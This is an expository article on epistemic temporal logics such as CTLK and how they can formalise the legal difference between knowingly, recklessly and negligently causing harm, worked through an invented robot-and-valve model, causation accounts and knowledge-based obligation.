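# Epistemic temporal logics for knowingly or negligently causing harm

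## Culpable states of mind, runs and knowledge

Epistemic temporal logics are formal languages for describing what agents know and how their knowledge changes over time. Computer scientists use them mainly to specify and check systems, such as communication protocols or railway signals, whose interacting parts each act on incomplete information about the others. These logics can also express the distinction in criminal law between causing harm and causing it while knowing that it will follow. They do not determine which condition on an agent's knowledge should make a harmful course of events a violation, and there are several rival answers.

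A robot operates a valve on a pipe into a service tunnel, and a worker is inside the tunnel. In one history, the robot reads a sensor that never errs, learns that the worker is there, and opens the valve. In another, it opens the valve without reading the sensor. The worker suffers the same injury in both. The two histories differ at the moment of opening in whether the robot knows about the worker, but a log of valve movements and injuries would be the same for each.

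### The legal scale

A prosecutor normally has to prove two things, a forbidden act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). A standard scale for the second is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drew up for legislatures to adapt. For the result of someone's conduct, such as an injury, its four levels are these:

- A person acts *purposely* when it is their "conscious object" to cause the result.
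- A person acts *knowingly* when they are aware that it is "practically certain" that their conduct will cause it.
- A person acts *recklessly* when they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that it will follow.
- A person acts *negligently* when they "should be aware" of such a risk and fail to perceive it.

Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from a standard. For recklessness, the standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person in the actor's situation. For negligence, it is the care that a reasonable person would take in that situation. The levels of culpability are cumulative, so proof that someone acted knowingly also establishes recklessness and negligence. Where an offence requires knowledge that a fact exists, awareness of a high probability that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not.

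Strict liability, which section 2.05 of the Code calls absolute liability, ranks below all four, and under it the state of mind does not matter. The Code confines it to petty offences and to offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. *The Psychology and the Mens Rea* (Creim and Burrow, 2025) treats the five as one hierarchy, which most American states use. Federal criminal statutes, however, have no uniform standards for mental states and no generally applicable definitions of the terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026).

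Broersen (2010), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea*, matches each level of the scale with the excuses it rules out. Someone accused of a purposeful offence can reply that they had no bad intentions. Where knowledge is enough for guilt, that reply fails, but "I did not know what I was doing" still works. Where recklessness is enough, being unsure of the outcome is no longer an excuse. Under negligence, even a complete failure to realise the consequences is no excuse, since a reasonable agent would have foreseen them, and under strict liability no excuse about the mind works. Broersen adds that the finer grades matter most for serious offences. A police officer will not listen to a pedestrian who says they did not know they were crossing on red, but the same excuse is considered when somebody has died.

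The discussion leaves out purpose from here on. Broersen omits it because his logic has no goals or intentions, and the logic below has none either. The logic below can express that the robot knew opening the valve would injure the worker, but not that the robot opened it *in order to* injure the worker. Omitting purpose loses less than it might seem to. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) repeats an English law-reform example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Under the Code, that is roughly a case of knowledge, and Ashton expects algorithms to do criminal harm more often as a side effect like this than by aiming at it.

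Opening the valve after reading the sensor is then a case of knowingly causing harm. Opening it without reading the sensor would be reckless if the robot was aware that the tunnel might be occupied, and negligent if it should have been aware of this but was not. Awareness is a mental state, and it is not obvious what it means for a valve controller, so the logic uses a condition on information instead.

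### Runs, local states and indistinguishability

The model behind the logic is the *interpreted system*. Several research groups developed it independently, as Lomuscio and Penczek recount in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2015), and the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi made it popular. It remains the standard choice. For example, *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) applies it to vehicles meeting at an intersection.

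*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses 2016) defines a *global state* as a snapshot of the whole system at one instant. It consists of a *local state* for each agent and one for the environment, which holds whatever the agents' states leave out. An agent's local state is the information the agent may use to choose its next action. This could be the contents of its memory, or every event it has observed so far. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* (2004) makes explicit that a local state need not include the agent's earlier local states. How much agents remember is a separate modelling choice.

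A *run* ρ assigns a global state ρ(t) to every time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *system* R is a set of runs, and it becomes an interpreted system once an *interpretation* π fixes which basic facts hold where. Since a fact can be false early in a run and true later, truth belongs to a *point* (ρ, t), which is a run together with a time. Write ρ_i(t) for the local state of agent i at that point. Two definitions then do most of the work:

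- The points (ρ, t) and (ρ′, t′) are *indistinguishable* to agent i when ρ_i(t) = ρ′_i(t′).
- Agent i *knows* φ at (ρ, t), in symbols K_i φ, when φ holds at every point of the system that i cannot distinguish from (ρ, t).

The idea goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work on knowledge in the 1960s. Here, points serve as the possible worlds. Halpern and Moses applied the idea to networks of computers in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*.

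None of this requires the agent to think or compute anything. An outside observer ascribes the knowledge to the agent, based on the information in its local state. This answers an objection Moses raises, that the "agent" may be a ten-line program with no soul. Even the switch of a bedside lamp knows, when it is in the OFF position, that the lamp is dark. In the ON position, it knows that the lamp is shining if the bulb, cord and plug work in every run in R, but not if some run in R has a burnt-out bulb.

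The lamp example shows that what an agent knows depends on the runs that did not happen as well as the one that did, which matters a good deal for blame. Moses gives another case, in which a message from Alice reaches Bob one step after she sends it. If the network can lose messages, Alice does not know at that moment that the message has arrived. If the network always delivers in one step, she does know, even though the events in the run are the same. A program can test whether x = 0 by looking at its own local state, as *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* explains, but nobody can evaluate a test for knowledge without considering the rest of the system. The choice of R therefore partly determines what the agent knew.

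The choice of R also has to account for a difference between K_i and the law. Practical certainty is enough for knowledge under the Code, but if R includes even one run in which the sensor fails, however improbable, the robot does not know that the worker is inside. A modeller can leave such runs out of R and accept the idealisation, or can use a measure of certainty. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, describes an extension that measures the share of indistinguishable states in which a fact holds. In an aviation model, a pilot lacks awareness of a stall if the aircraft is stalling and the pilot's certainty of it is below 5%, a threshold that Raimondi calls arbitrary. The plain logic has no such measure, and so has no counterpart to the word "substantial" in the Code's definition of risk.

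### The language CTLK

CTL, or computation tree logic, is a standard language for systems whose future can branch. CTLK adds an operator K_i for each agent. Without the operators for the knowledge of groups, which a single robot does not need, the grammar that Lomuscio and Penczek give is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | K_i φ | AX φ | AG φ | A(φ U φ)

where p is any basic fact, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The implication φ → ψ abbreviates ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), so it is false only where φ is true and ψ false.

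Lomuscio and Penczek evaluate formulas at global states instead of points. Every agent has a *protocol*, a function from its local states to the actions open to it there, and the joint actions of the agents and the environment carry the system from one global state to the next. A *path* from g is a sequence of global states that begins at g and follows these transitions. At a global state g the operators have the following meanings:

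- AX φ ("in every next state, φ"): on every path from g, φ holds one step later.
- AG φ ("always, φ"): on every path from g, φ holds at g and at every later state.
- A(φ U ψ) ("φ until ψ"): every path from g reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds at each state before it.
- EX φ ("in some next state, φ"): φ holds one step later on at least one path. It abbreviates ¬AX ¬φ.
- EF φ ("possibly at some time, φ"): on at least one path φ holds at g or later. It abbreviates ¬AG ¬φ.
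- K_i φ ("i knows φ"): φ holds at every reachable global state in which i has the same local state as in g.

In an example from Lomuscio and Penczek, two trains share a tunnel with room for one, and a controller operates the signals. The formula AG(train1_in_tunnel → K_1 ¬train2_in_tunnel) is true in this example, which means that whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not. While train 1 is outside, it does not know whether train 2 is in the tunnel.

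The order of the operators changes the meaning. K_i AX φ means that the agent knows now that φ will hold after the next step. AX K_i φ means that after the next step, whatever it is, the agent will know φ. A person about to open a letter doesn't yet know what it says but will know after opening it, so something like the second formula holds and the first does not.

### The laws of knowledge

Knowledge in this sense obeys the laws of a system that logicians call S5. In the usual labelling:

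- K: K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ). An agent that knows an implication and its first part also knows its second part.
- T: K_i φ → φ. Whatever an agent knows is true.
- 4: K_i φ → K_i K_i φ. An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- 5: ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ. An agent that does not know something knows that it does not.
- Necessitation: if φ is a law of the logic, then so is K_i φ.

The first and the last would hold for any operator that means "true at all the points in a given class". The middle three hold because having the same local state is an equivalence relation. Law T holds because every point is indistinguishable from itself, so the actual point is always in the class. Laws 4 and 5 hold because all points with the same local state share one class of indistinguishable points. K_i φ is therefore true at every point in the class if φ holds throughout it, and false at every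 point if φ fails anywhere in it.

This is a very strong notion of knowledge, as Raimondi notes. Law K and necessitation together imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. Under law T, knowledge, unlike belief, must be true, so a robot whose faulty sensor reports an empty tunnel does not know that the tunnel is empty if the worker is in it.

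Law 5 fits the legal definition of negligence poorly. Under the Code, a negligent person fails to perceive a risk, but law 5 implies that an S5 agent that does not know its act is safe always knows that it does not know. The logic therefore cannot directly represent the inadvertent wrongdoer, who is the central figure in the law of negligence.

### The valve example in full

The robot story becomes a complete model once it includes all the alternatives. This model is invented for illustration. At time 0 the worker is either in the tunnel or out of it, and stays put for the rest of the run. The robot first checks the sensor or skips the check, then opens the valve or waits. The sensor is perfect, and harm occurs only if the valve opens with the worker inside. The worker's location and the robot's two moves each have two possibilities, so there are eight runs.

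| Run | Worker | First move | Robot's local state at time 1 | Second move | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | check | seen in | open | yes |
| 2 | in | check | seen in | wait | no |
| 3 | in | skip | not looked | open | yes |
| 4 | in | skip | not looked | wait | no |
| 5 | out | check | seen out | open | no |
| 6 | out | check | seen out | wait | no |
| 7 | out | skip | not looked | open | no |
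| 8 | out | skip | not looked | wait | no |

The two histories from the beginning are runs 1 and 3.

The robot's local state records its own moves and what the sensor showed. The worker's position is part of the environment and affects the robot's local state only through the sensor. The robot has no instrument that detects injuries. At time 0 its local state is "start" in all eight runs, since it has seen nothing yet. At time 1 it has three possible local states, which are listed in the table. At time 2 it has six, because each of the three is combined with "opened" or "waited".

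The robot has nothing left to do after its second move, but the run must continue. *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL∗K Specifications* (Kong and Lomuscio, 2017) defines paths as infinite sequences, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses models in which every state has at least one successor. From time 3 on, each run therefore stays in an idle loop, a final state that leads only to itself. The robot's local state there records what it saw and did, and that it has finished. The model has 22 global states and 16 local states of the robot.

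Three basic facts label the states. "In" holds wherever the worker is in the tunnel. "Harm" holds from time 2 onwards in runs 1 and 3. "Opened" holds only at time 2, directly after the robot has opened the valve. CTLK has no names for actions, so a formula can refer to an action only through a label on the state that follows it. Kong and Lomuscio do the same in their train example, where "broken" records that a train performed the action of breaking down in the previous step. If "opened" stayed true forever, it would mean "the valve has been opened at some time", and a formula about the next step could then be true because of an opening long before. Moses uses separate propositions for what an agent is doing and what it did.

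The formula AG(harm → in) is true everywhere, because nobody is hurt when the tunnel is empty. EF harm is true at the start of runs 1 to 4 and false at the start of runs 5 to 8. The robot is in the same local state at the start of all eight runs, so it does not know whether EF harm is true.

The formula that matters most for blame is K_r AX(opened → harm), which means that the robot r knows that if the valve is open at the next step, there is harm. At time 1 in run 1, just after the check, two next states are possible. If the robot opens the valve, both "opened" and "harm" hold in the next state. If it waits, "opened" is false, so the implication is true. AX(opened → harm) therefore holds. The robot's local state is "seen in", and the only global state with that local state is the present one, which runs 1 and 2 share, so K_r AX(opened → harm) is also true.

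At time 1 in run 3, just after the skip, the worker is also inside, so AX(opened → harm) is again true. But the robot's local state is "not looked", as it is at time 1 of runs 7 and 8, where the worker is out. From those states the robot can open the valve and harm nobody, so AX(opened → harm) is false there. One such state is enough to make K_r AX(opened → harm) false after the skip in run 3.

After a skip, the robot also does not know that opening is harmless. K_r AX(opened → ¬harm) fails because of the state that run 3 is in. The robot cannot tell "in" from "out", and by law 5 it knows that it cannot.

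Yet the robot could have found out. At time 0 the formula K_r EX(K_r in ∨ K_r ¬in), with ∨ for "or", is true in every run. It means the robot knows that after one possible next step, the check, it will know where the worker is. After the skip the formula is false, since the robot learns nothing about the worker by opening or waiting.

In the model, whether the robot knows that opening the valve will cause harm depends on which runs are included. Suppose that the tunnel is never empty, and delete runs 5 to 8. In run 3 the robot still skips the check, opens the valve and injures the worker, with the same local state as before. But the worker is now inside at every state where the robot has not looked, so K_r AX(opened → harm), which was false after the skip, becomes true. Anyone who wants to convict or acquit on the basis of such a formula therefore has to defend the choice of runs first.

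### Implications about actions the agent does not have

A problem remains at time 0, because the robot cannot open the valve with its first move. "Opened" is therefore false in every next state, which makes "opened → harm" true there, so K_r AX(opened → harm) holds at the start of all eight runs. K_r AX(opened → ¬harm) holds for the same reason. In ordinary English, the two formulas would mean the robot is sure that opening the valve would hurt someone and also sure that it would not. They are consistent because the valve has not opened in any next state, but neither bears on the robot's guilt.

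Logicians say that such an implication is *vacuously* true. Gurfinkel and Chechik use the standard example, AG(request → AF acknowledgment), where AF means "on every path, sooner or later". A system in which nobody ever makes a request satisfies this requirement. They cite researchers at IBM in Haifa who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with the programs that run AI agents, describes the same mistake in hand-written checks on an agent's output, where, unlike in model checking, no tool exists to catch it.

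The cure is to add that the action is available. EX opened is true exactly where the robot has the option of opening the valve. The values for the whole model are:

| Robot's local state | EX opened | K_r AX(opened → harm) | K_r AX(opened → ¬harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start (time 0) | false | true | true |
| seen in (time 1) | true | true | false |
| seen out (time 1) | true | false | true |
| not looked (time 1) | true | false | false |
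| all local states from time 2 on | false | true | true |

Only the three middle rows give information about the robot's position. If a rule used the third column alone, every run would contain a moment of "knowledge of harm", including run 8, in which the robot never touches the valve and the tunnel is empty. If the rule also requires EX opened, only the state after a check with the worker inside qualifies. Whether the robot then opens the valve depends on the run, and the next state shows it.

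There are two places to put the extra condition, outside the knowledge operator or inside it:

- EX opened ∧ K_r AX(opened → harm)
- K_r(EX opened ∧ AX(opened → harm))

In the first, the robot has the option, and in the second it also knows that it does. In the valve model, the robot knows it has the option whenever it has it, because its options depend only on its local state. In interpreted systems generally, the protocol assigns a set of actions to each local state, so an agent has the same actions wherever it has the same information. Work on the strategic abilities of agents makes the same assumption explicitly, from Bulling and Jamroga's *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability* to *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023), which calls models that satisfy it "uniform".

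*Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Jamroga, 2003) explains why an agent must have the same actions available in states it cannot distinguish. If the actions differed, the agent could tell the states apart by looking at its options. For example, if an interlock removed the option of opening whenever the tunnel was empty, a robot that had skipped the check could infer from seeing "open" among its options that the worker was inside. A model that gave the robot the local state "not looked" whether or not the tunnel was empty would leave out information that the robot has.

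In such a model, whether the robot knowingly caused harm in run 3 would also depend on which of the two formulas is used. AX(opened → harm) is true when the worker is inside, and vacuously true when the worker is outside because the robot cannot then open the valve. K_r AX(opened → harm) would therefore hold after the skip, making the first formula true in run 3 and the second false.

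## The view that the harmful outcome is enough

The simplest rule, the *outcome rule*, counts a run as a violation if the harm occurs in it, whatever the agent knew. In CTLK the prohibition is AG ¬harm, which for a single run requires only that harm never holds in that run. Of the eight runs in the valve example, runs 1 and 3 violate the rule. They count equally as violations, although the robot saw the worker in run 1 and never looked in run 3.

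The restriction to a single run is needed because AG covers every path from a state. At the start of run 2, the worker is in the tunnel and the robot could still open the valve, so AG ¬harm is false there even though nobody gets hurt in run 2. Checking every path suits a judgment about a design, but a judgment about a finished run considers only the path the system took.

### The case for ignoring knowledge

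An inspector, or software that monitors traces one at a time, can apply the rule to a finished run using only that run's trace. The inspector needs a record of whether anyone got hurt, but not the robot's program or a view about which other runs were possible. Deleting runs 5 to 8 from the model changed what the robot knew in run 3, but the worker is still injured in that run. The record must come from outside the robot, because the robot's local states are the same in run 3 as in run 7, where the tunnel is empty.

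The rule also prevents anyone from using ignorance as an excuse. If only knowing harm counts, whoever builds the robot has a reason to leave the sensor switched off. Suppose the tunnel is occupied one time in ten, a check costs the operator 1, a violation costs 100 and a delay costs nothing. Under the outcome rule, opening the valve without checking costs 10 on average, while checking and opening it only if the tunnel is empty costs 1, so the operator, who is able to check, has a reason to pay for the check. Under a rule that punishes only knowing harm, opening the valve without checking costs nothing, so the operator saves money by not checking.

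This is strict liability, for which Broersen's logic also has operators, and under it even a careful agent can commit a violation. If the sensor could fail, a robot might check it, read "out", open the valve and injure the worker. Its run would count as a violation just as run 1 does, even though the robot checked. The rule still gives the robot a reason to check.

### Harm that the agent did not cause

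Harm can also occur without the agent causing it. None of the eight runs is like this, so suppose the pipe is corroded and will burst at the second step whatever the robot does, injuring anyone inside. The robot then breaks the outcome rule even if it checks, sees the worker and waits.

An obvious repair is to count a run as a violation when harm occurs in it and, at some earlier moment, a path without harm was still open. In CTL, the second part is EG ¬harm, short for ¬A(true U harm). This repair and the pipe cases that test it are invented for illustration. In runs 1 and 3, EG ¬harm is true just before the robot opens the valve, because it could have waited, so both runs remain violations. With a worker under the corroded pipe, EG ¬harm is false from the start, so the run in which the robot waits is not a violation.

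The condition gives the wrong result if the pipe bursts only sometimes. Suppose the robot waits, the pipe bursts and the worker gets hurt. The worker would have been unharmed on the path where the pipe held, so the run counts as a violation even though the robot's behavior made no difference. The condition should instead compare what the robot did with what else it could have done while the rest of the world stayed the same. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) defines a similar notion for games, called causal backward responsibility. A group of players has this responsibility if it could have avoided the outcome from some point on, with everything else held fixed. Under a suitable translation, this corresponds exactly to *but-for* causes, those without which the outcome would not have occurred.

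But-for causation has its own well-known difficulty, which arises when the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose the pipe is certain to burst, and the robot, having seen the worker, opens the valve just before it does. Opening the valve injures the worker, but it isn't a but-for cause, because the burst would have injured the worker if the robot had done nothing. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Neither could have saved the bottle by holding back alone, but together they could have. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Billy scores 0 on a measure called the degree of responsibility, while he and Suzy each score a half on causal backward responsibility.

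Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, use a definition of cause, due to Batusov and Soutchanski, that avoids asking what would have happened otherwise. It belongs to the *situation calculus*, a logical language in which every change results from a named action and a situation is a history of actions. The procedure works backwards through the trace:

1. Find the action that made the effect true, with the effect staying true from then on. This is the primary cause.
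2. Work out what had to hold just before that action for it to be possible and to have that effect.
3. If that condition was false at the start, find the action that made it true, which is an indirect cause, and repeat.

If the valve opens before the pipe bursts, the opening is the primary cause and the burst comes too late to be one. If the robot waits, the burst is the cause, because the definition does not distinguish agents' actions from natural events. The actions must form a single sequence, so a modeller has to put one first even if the valve opens and the pipe bursts at the same instant.

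Causing harm in this sense does not imply being to blame for it. In run 1, the robot can open the valve only at its second move, so its first move, the check, made the opening possible. If the model treats the check as a precondition, the check counts as an indirect cause of the injury, even though nobody would blame the robot for checking.

When outcomes depend on chance, a further distinction is needed. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) splits each event into the agent's action and the environment's reaction, which the agent does not control. An action *certainly causes* an effect if it is a cause in every execution of the agent's sequence of actions, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in some. The number of executions grows exponentially with the number of chancy actions, so instead of checking each one, the paper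 reduces a question about causes in one situation to questions about the situation before it. If opening the valve onto a worker injured them only some of the time, it would possibly cause the injury, and the outcome rule for finished runs would count only the runs in which it actually caused the injury.

### An agent need not know what caused the harm

The causes discussed so far are those that an outside observer with a full record would find. The agent may be unable to find them, even if it knows every action that took place and that the harm occurred. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, prove this with a driverless car that suffers damage if it turns while its collision-avoidance system is corrupted. The car drives from intersection I to J and turns there. A hacker then corrupts the system, and the car drives on to K and turns again. At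 the end it is damaged.

If the system was sound at the start, the damage happened at K, and the causes are the first drive, the hack, the second drive and the turn at K. If the system was already corrupted, the damage happened at J, and the causes are the first drive and the turn at J. The hack came too late to matter in that case. The agent does not know whether the system was corrupted at the start and learns nothing about this from the five actions, so it considers both histories possible at the end. The actions and the effect are the same in both, but the causes differ, so the agent does not know what the causes are. In particular, it cannot tell whether the hacker contributed to the damage.

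Such ignorance can be partial, and a later test can remove it. In an example from Khan and Lespérance, a robot drops a block, makes it brittle by rapid cooling, cools a second block in the same way, then picks up the first and drops it again, and the first block ends up broken. The robot does not know whether the first block was fragile to begin with. It knows that the first drop was a cause and that cooling the second block was not, but it is unsure about the other three actions. In fact the block was not fragile at first, and those three actions were also causes. The robot knows that a block is initially fragile exactly if it is made of glass, so it can identify all the causes by testing afterwards whether the first block is glass. In general, a yes-or-no test is enough if every history that fits its actual result has the same causes as the actual history.

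An agent may not even know that the harm occurred. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes a robot that travels through two locations. It knows that one of them is risky, but not which one. Entering the risky location may make the robot vulnerable to attack, but it does not observe whether this happened. After the trip, it has to test itself to learn that it is vulnerable, and then test the second location to learn whether moving there was a cause. The valve robot has no such tests, and after run 3 it does not know that it has injured anybody.

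An outside inspector can still apply the outcome rule. But if an agent cannot tell which of its actions did the harm, it does not know which to avoid next time, and this limits what it can learn from a verdict. Learning the cause afterwards also does not mean that the agent knew it beforehand. With an injury detector, the robot in run 3 would learn at time 2 that opening the valve had hurt someone, but at time 1 it still did not know that this would happen.

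### What the rule demands of a design

When the outcome rule applies to every run of a design, it does make a demand on knowledge, although the formula AG ¬harm contains no knowledge operator. This follows from a theorem that Moses calls the *Knowledge of Preconditions principle*. It needs two definitions:

- A fact ψ is a *necessary condition* for an action in a system R if ψ is true at every point of R where the agent performs the action.
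- An action is a *conscious action* for agent i in R if i's local state completely determines whether i performs it. At any two points with the same local state, i performs the action at both or at neither.

If an agent follows a deterministic program and gets to move at every step, all its actions are "conscious" in the sense used here, which has nothing to do with awareness. The theorem is that if ψ is a necessary condition for a conscious action of agent i, then K_i ψ is also a necessary condition for it.

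To prove this, suppose that i performs the action at some point without knowing ψ. By the definition of knowledge, ψ is false at some point where i has the same local state. Since the action is conscious, i performs it there as well, so ψ is not a necessary condition for the action.

One of Moses's examples is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. The requirement does not mention knowledge, but when the machine cannot reach the bank, it has to turn away Alice, who has enough money, because it would have the same information about a customer with none. Likewise, if a legal system must jail only guilty people, its judges must know that the people they jail are guilty.

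Applying the theorem to the valve requires dividing up the eight runs, which together cover everything the robot could do. Opening the valve is not a conscious action in the system of all eight, because in the local state "not looked" the robot opens it in runs 3 and 7 and waits in runs 4 and 8. A deterministic design fixes one action for each local state, which gives six different patterns of behaviour, each with one run for a worker inside and one for a worker outside.

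| Design | Runs | Does harm occur in any run? | Does the robot know the tunnel is empty whenever it opens the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then open in either case | 1, 5 | yes | no |
| Check, then open only if the worker is out | 2, 5 | no | yes |
| Check, then open only if the worker is in | 1, 6 | yes | no |
| Check, then wait in either case | 2, 6 | no | it never opens |
| Skip, then open | 3, 7 | yes | no |
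| Skip, then wait | 4, 8 | no | it never opens |

Opening the valve with the worker inside always causes harm. In a design that never causes harm, an empty tunnel is therefore a necessary condition for opening the valve, and by the theorem the robot must know that the tunnel is empty whenever it opens the valve. The robot cannot know this after skipping the check, so a design that never causes harm never has the robot skip the check and then open the valve.

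Conversely, a robot that opens the valve only when it knows the tunnel is empty never hurts anyone, because whatever an agent knows is true. For these designs, "never cause harm" and "never open without knowing that it is safe" are therefore equivalent. A robot that never opens the valve satisfies both, so a designer who wants the valve to open when needed must require that separately.

Engineers already build this demand into learning systems with a *shield*, a component that restricts a learning agent to actions judged safe. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in, given what it has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in every state in that set. After a skip, the set for the valve robot would contain both "in" and "out", and a shield against any risk of harm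 would prevent the robot from opening the valve. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of observations that fit more than one state, so computing a shield for a large system takes a lot of computation.

The theorem requires the agent's local state to determine whether the action happens. Suppose the robot skips the check and always sends the command to open, but an interlock silently cancels the command whenever the tunnel is occupied. Nobody gets hurt, and the robot never knows that the tunnel is empty. The opening depends on the interlock as well as the robot, so it is not the robot's conscious action. A designer can thus satisfy the outcome rule by putting the necessary information outside the agent. Moses also notes that the theorem as stated does not cover asynchronous systems, though variants of it do. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) uses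 the theorem for deterministic protocols in synchronous systems, where the current time is part of every local state.

### Luck in a single run

Runs 3 and 7 belong to the same design, "skip, then open". In both, the robot skips the check and opens the valve, with the same local state at every step. The runs differ only in where the worker is. The design fails because of run 3, but when finished runs are judged individually, only run 3 is a violation, even though the robot did and knew the same things in both.

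The Knowledge of Preconditions principle cannot remove this difference, because its premise is about every run of a system. In run 7 the valve opened into an empty tunnel, but that does not show whether the robot knew the tunnel was empty. Applying the principle to a system that contains only run 7 does not help, since with no other run to compare, the robot would count as knowing that the tunnel was empty simply because it was. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) has the same limitation. It proves that forward responsibility, which concerns what players can bring about from the outset, is equivalent to a form of backward responsibility on *all* plays of the game, so it does not establish the equivalence for a single play.

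A design that only has to succeed with high probability can be acceptable even if, in some runs, the agent acts while certain of failure. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives an example in which Alice and Bob are supposed to fire together. When Alice fires, the probability that Bob fires too must be at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Bob replies "yes" if he receives at least one message and "no" otherwise, and his reply can also get lost. Alice then fires whatever happens, while Bob fires only if he received a message. The two fire together with probability 0.99, so the design is acceptable. But with probability 0.009, both of Alice's messages are lost and Bob's "no" arrives, so Alice fires while certain that Bob will not.

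The principle does hold on average. Zamir and Moses prove that, under an independence condition that conscious actions always meet, an agent's average degree of belief in a fact when it acts equals the probability that the fact holds when it acts. When Alice fires, the probability is 0.891 that she has received a "yes" and is certain that Bob is firing, 0.009 that she has received a "no" and is certain that he is not, and 0.1 that she has no answer and believes to degree 0.99 that he is firing. Her average degree of belief is 0.99, which is also the probability of success. It also follows that if a condition holds in 99% of the cases in which an agent acts, the agent must believe in it to degree at least 0.9 in at least 90% of those cases. The result does not constrain the agent's belief in the remaining cases, so a limit of one injury per hundred openings could admit a design in which the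 robot occasionally opens the valve knowing that the worker is inside.

Anyone who applies the outcome rule to finished runs has to defend treating run 3 and run 7 differently. One reason is that only run 3 has an injured person to compensate. Another is that a log of valve movements and injuries contains no sign of a problem in run 7. But if the robot's wrong was opening the valve without looking, it committed the same wrong in run 7. Only a rule that refers to the robot's knowledge can count both runs as violations without also counting run 5, where the robot looked first.

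## The view that the agent must have known of the harm

*The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan 2006) develops a logic in which an agent's duties depend on what she knows. In its example, Uma is a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill and vomiting. Until someone tells her, Uma has no duty to treat him and does nothing wrong by staying at home. She acquires the duty when Sam's daughter Ann comes to her house with the news, even though Sam is no more ill than before.

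### How knowledge creates a duty

The model closely resembles an interpreted system. A *global history* is a run, a sequence of all the events that take place. An agent's *local history* serves as its local state. It contains only the events the agent observes, with a clock tick in place of each event it misses, so agents remember everything they have seen and always know the time.

Every infinite global history also has a *value*, a number that is the same for all agents. Pacuit and colleagues say that assigning these numbers is a job for an ethicist, or perhaps a court. An action a is *good* at a given moment, written G(a), if every best continuation of the history so far includes a. Agent i has a duty to do a if i is the only agent who can do it and i knows that a is good, written K_i G(a).

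In the example, Sam vomits at most once, Ann tells Uma at most once and Uma treats Sam at most once. Ann never lies, so her message can only come after the vomiting. The values are these:

| Does Sam fall ill? | Does Uma treat him? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 |

Treating a healthy man lowers the value because it embarrasses the doctor.

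Suppose Sam has vomited and Ann has not yet spoken. The continuations in which Uma treats Sam are worth 1 and the others 0, so treating him is good. But Uma has observed only clock ticks, which also fit histories in which Sam is well. The best continuation of such a history is worth 2, and Uma leaves Sam alone in it. Treating him is not good there, so Uma does not know that it is good, and she has no duty to treat him. After Ann's message, every history that fits Uma's observations contains the vomiting. The best continuations of all these histories are worth 1 and include the treatment, so Uma has a duty to treat Sam.

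This works if "doing a" means doing it sooner or later, one of two readings the paper allows. The paper's proof uses the other reading, on which the action must come next. On that reading, treating Sam next week would also be worth 1, so treating him now would not be the only best course, and the duty would disappear. Pacuit and colleagues say that immediate treatment is best, but their four values include no penalty for delay.

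Because Uma does not know that Ann's father is ill, Ann has a duty to tell her. Ann knows about the illness, and if Uma will treat him only after hearing about it, every best continuation includes Ann's message.

The same definitions apply to the valve robot if runs with an injury have value 0 and runs without one have value 1. When the robot has seen the worker, it knows that every best continuation has it waiting, so it has a duty to wait. When it has skipped the check, it has no such duty, because for all it knows the tunnel is empty, in which case opening the valve is just as good as waiting. The robot in run 3 has therefore breached no duty, and would have breached none even if the tunnel were almost never empty. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) instead ranks actions by their average value over the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, which can take numerical risk into account.

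### Duties that new information can remove

K_i G(a) is true when G(a) holds in every history that the agent cannot rule out. Learning something rules out some of those histories, which can make K_i G(a) true but cannot make it false. New information can therefore create a duty of this kind but never remove one. Pacuit and colleagues call such a duty *absolute*, and it lasts until the agent has done what it requires.

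Many real duties can lapse when the agent learns more. For example, Uma is about to inject a hospital patient with a drug, d, which has a better record than the alternative, d′. A nurse, Rebecca, knows that the patient is allergic to d. It seems that Uma ought to give d until Rebecca tells her about the allergy, and d′ afterwards. If her duty to give d had been absolute, she would still have it after Rebecca told her.

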